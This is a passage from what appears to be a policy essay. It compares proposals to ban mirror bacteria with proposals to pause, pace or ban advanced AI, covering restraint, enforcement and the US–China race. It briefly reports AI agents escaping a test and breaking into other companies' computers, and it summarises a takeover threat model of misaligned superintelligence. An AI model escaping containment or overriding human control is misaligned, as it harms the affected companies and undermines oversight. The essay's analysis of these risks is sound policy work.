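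8.2 billion / 1,000,000 = 8,200 deaths

and the main gain would be another way of making molecules that chemists can already make.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that governments ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent two earlier steps, making a full set of mirror genes and making a full set of mirror proteins. They suggested considering whether to monitor sales of some components. Research on individual mirror molecules would continue without new restrictions, as would much of the research on artificial cells. This is fine-grained relinquishment in Kurzweil's sense, although they mention neither Joy nor Bostrom in the article's main text.

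The ban would have no end date, but it would be open to reconsideration if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Scientists could gather some of that evidence without risking the release of a mirror organism by testing how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules.

It is less clear at what stage of research a ban should begin. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* describes a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins, as a direct step towards mirror life, and suggests that the United States and China limit its development. But a mirror ribosome might also be a good way to make drugs, so banning it would mean giving up more potential benefits than banning only the complete organism.

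### Doubts and official responses

Few scientists have defended making mirror bacteria. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have long supported gain-of-function research, concluded in June 2026 that mirror organisms fail their test for risky experiments. They argued that if an escape could be an existential disaster, people must take even a remote chance of it seriously. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, agrees with them about mirror organisms but thinks that making flu viruses more dangerous fails the same test. Virologists at least claim that their experiments help them prepare for viruses that might arise naturally, whereas mirror bacteria will not.

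Some doubt remains about how well a mirror bacterium would survive. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers noted that its reversed molecules might help it evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers still warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic in some scenarios. These doubts are a reason for more research on mirror molecules but a weak reason to build the organism, since that is the one experiment that could cause the catastrophe.

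Scientists have discussed mirror bacteria at conferences in Paris, Manchester and, on 28 September 2026, Singapore. Wain-Hobson reports that a footnote in the American policy of July 2026 adds creating mirror organisms to the research that the government will not fund.

That same month, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed a strategy to stop anyone from creating mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises their reasoning. Containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds, so governments cannot wait and adjust their rules as they learn. Secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are available worldwide. If the United States and its allies acted without China, they might provoke the competition they wanted to avoid. RAND also expects that some scientists may go ahead anyway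 because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk. Hardly anyone could succeed now, but more people will be able to as methods improve.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The campaign about artificial intelligence began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among its sources on the danger. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company that summer.

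Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of Drexler's active shields, went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. They argue that developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals, so it may pursue things nobody intended. In their view, if such a system were far more capable than people, it would achieve its goals at their expense, and its developers would have no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty to stop the development of more capable AI. International monitors would supervise advanced chips, and countries would restrict research into more efficient methods. As a last resort, countries would destroy a data centre operating in breach of the treaty.

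This proposal resembles the uranium plan of 1946, with Joy's limits on knowledge added. The claim that disaster is nearly certain is the weakest part of the case, because nobody has observed a superintelligence or knows how training methods will change. But someone who put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent could still think a halt worthwhile.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new statement that set conditions instead of a time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 800 people had signed when it came out on 22 October, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI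 Safety Newsletter 65*.

The proposal is a moratorium that might never end. The statement names no one to judge the consensus or enforce the prohibition. The prohibition would also let companies build systems just short of superintelligence, and nobody has a reliable way to tell how close a system is.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a more limited request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research that AI increasingly does itself. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' computers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace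 automated research* points out that the signatories ask only for the ability to slow this research, not for a pause.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter and soon proposed slowing AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian countries. He said that pacing did not mean halting, and he hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

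Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He is right that a delay is worth more when people can use it to learn. But anyone who wants to go a little further can always make this argument, since researchers will be able to learn even more from next year's models.

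The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The pause would cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about twice that, so the threshold would cover the kind of models companies were building in 2023. Companies also could not modify covered systems during the pause, which might prevent them from fixing safety faults.

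Both versions of the bill were still in committee that November. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and one of the bill's original sponsors called for a pause and a ban on the party's first day in control. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, and the president could veto it.

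On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off the main stage of training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives safety and security concerns as the reason. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the delay was about six weeks and that smaller-scale research continued. Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would let regulators forbid companies to train or release models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards, and would bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using a much stronger new model to improve its successors.

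OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, answered within hours. They proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people an AI may become, and raising the limit as safety methods improved. They did not say what would happen to a company that broke the limit. UA.News reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than create it at the cost of human control, which is a conditional promise of relinquishment.

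| Proposal | Kind of restraint | Until when | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Moratorium on models beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if they refused |
| Adamala and colleagues, December 2024 | Relinquishment of mirror organisms | No end date, unless compelling evidence removes the fear | Governments and funders |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Open-ended halt to more capable AI | No date | Countries under a treaty, by force if necessary |
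| Statement, October 2025 | Moratorium on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support | Not stated |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | None yet, only the means to slow down | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower pace | No date, though he hoped to gain a year or two | Evaluators and companies, later governments |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Relinquishment of superintelligence, moratorium on other advanced AI | Permanent for the first, until safety rules exist for the second | A new federal department |
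| Amodei, November 2026 | Slower pace | No date | Federal regulators |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Slower pace under a rising limit | Each limit lasts until safeguards are ready | Not stated |

### If rivals continue

President Trump refused to slow AI development. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he said he feared losing America's edge over China and that winning would help deal with the risks. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Truman had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb, but a bomb stays under the control of the country that builds it, whereas being first to build a superintelligence gains a country nothing if nobody can control it.

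Others doubt that the United States would lose to China if it slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not closely follow American ones. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down.

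A simple model shows how much time this might allow. Suppose that American companies slow to a fraction f of their old speed, while Chinese companies advance at the speed the Americans used to. A lead of L months then lasts

L / (1 − f) months

If the Americans work at half speed, a six-month lead over China lasts a year, and they end that year six months behind their old schedule. However gradually they slow down, their total delay when China draws level equals the length of their original lead. The longer estimate of that lead would allow a delay of a little over a year, roughly the low end of what Amodei wanted. A chip shortage might slow Chinese companies and allow a longer delay.

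Lifland (2026) thinks, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that many years of slower progress are necessary and that the United States would therefore need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal also allowed for the other side's refusal, but they did not ask their country to give up part of a short lead before negotiations began.

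Agreement with China would be difficult. Amodei wants China to cooperate but supports restricting sales of advanced chips to it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch plan on similar grounds.

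Companies have the same problem with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic's delay supports him, but it lasted only six weeks. A longer delay would cost a company more, and an agreement between competitors to slow down might break antitrust law.

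### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits that would be lost (Amodei, 2026). Max More had made the same objection to Joy, and it is much stronger here than against a ban on mirror bacteria. But a ban on superintelligence alone would leave existing AI available for medical research.

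The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every country. His answer would show whether he objects to such a pause as infeasible or as undesirable. If he would favour one, diplomacy might remove his main difficulty. If not, he has to show that AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz finds that he asserts this without explaining why.

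People who fear concentrated power object to enforcement itself. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture" to keep out newer rivals. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and let courts dissolve companies, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would give officials far more discretion than a ban on systems that vastly exceed people.

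Supporters of regulation reply that a few companies already hold this power and answer to fewer people than a government does. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI openly and are mostly wary of the industry. That may hold while a law is being written, but the companies will still be talking to their regulators every week after voters have lost interest.

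A ban on mirror bacteria would require much less enforcement power than limits on AI. Inspectors could monitor a few unusual supplies, and the ban would not affect most biologists' work. Limits on AI would affect chips, data centres and software that millions of people use, and Yudkowsky and Soares would also restrict published research.

### Surveys of technologies that people resisted

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged skeptics' frequent assumption that nobody has ever stopped a profitable technology. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and some medical research. From the 1970s until the 2000s, for instance, American rules prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. These cases show that valuable technologies can stall for decades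 and that people can hold back without a worldwide treaty. Holding back was not necessarily wise, however, and with the vaccine it probably was a mistake.

Grace collected striking examples rather than a random sample. AI Impacts' later list and Maas's collection applied stricter tests, but no such collection can measure how often restraint succeeds, because that requires counting the failures too. A list of 20 resisted technologies would suggest that restraint is common if people badly wanted 40 technologies in all, but rare if they wanted 2,000. These lists also miss forgotten cases of restraint, which Maas suspects are common, so they could either overstate or understate how often restraint succeeds.

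The technologies in these surveys also come with different incentives from AI. Most of the benefit of geoengineering, for instance, would go to the world as a whole. AI companies and their investors expect to keep much of the gain from AI. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News. Mirror bacteria are more like human cloning, which few people want.

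The letter of March 2023 gave human cloning and the alteration of inherited genes as examples of technologies that society had paused. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite wide agreement that nobody should do this yet. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not follow him. This could fairly count as successful restraint because the one violation affected very few people, but a single violation involving a mirror bacterium might affect many more.
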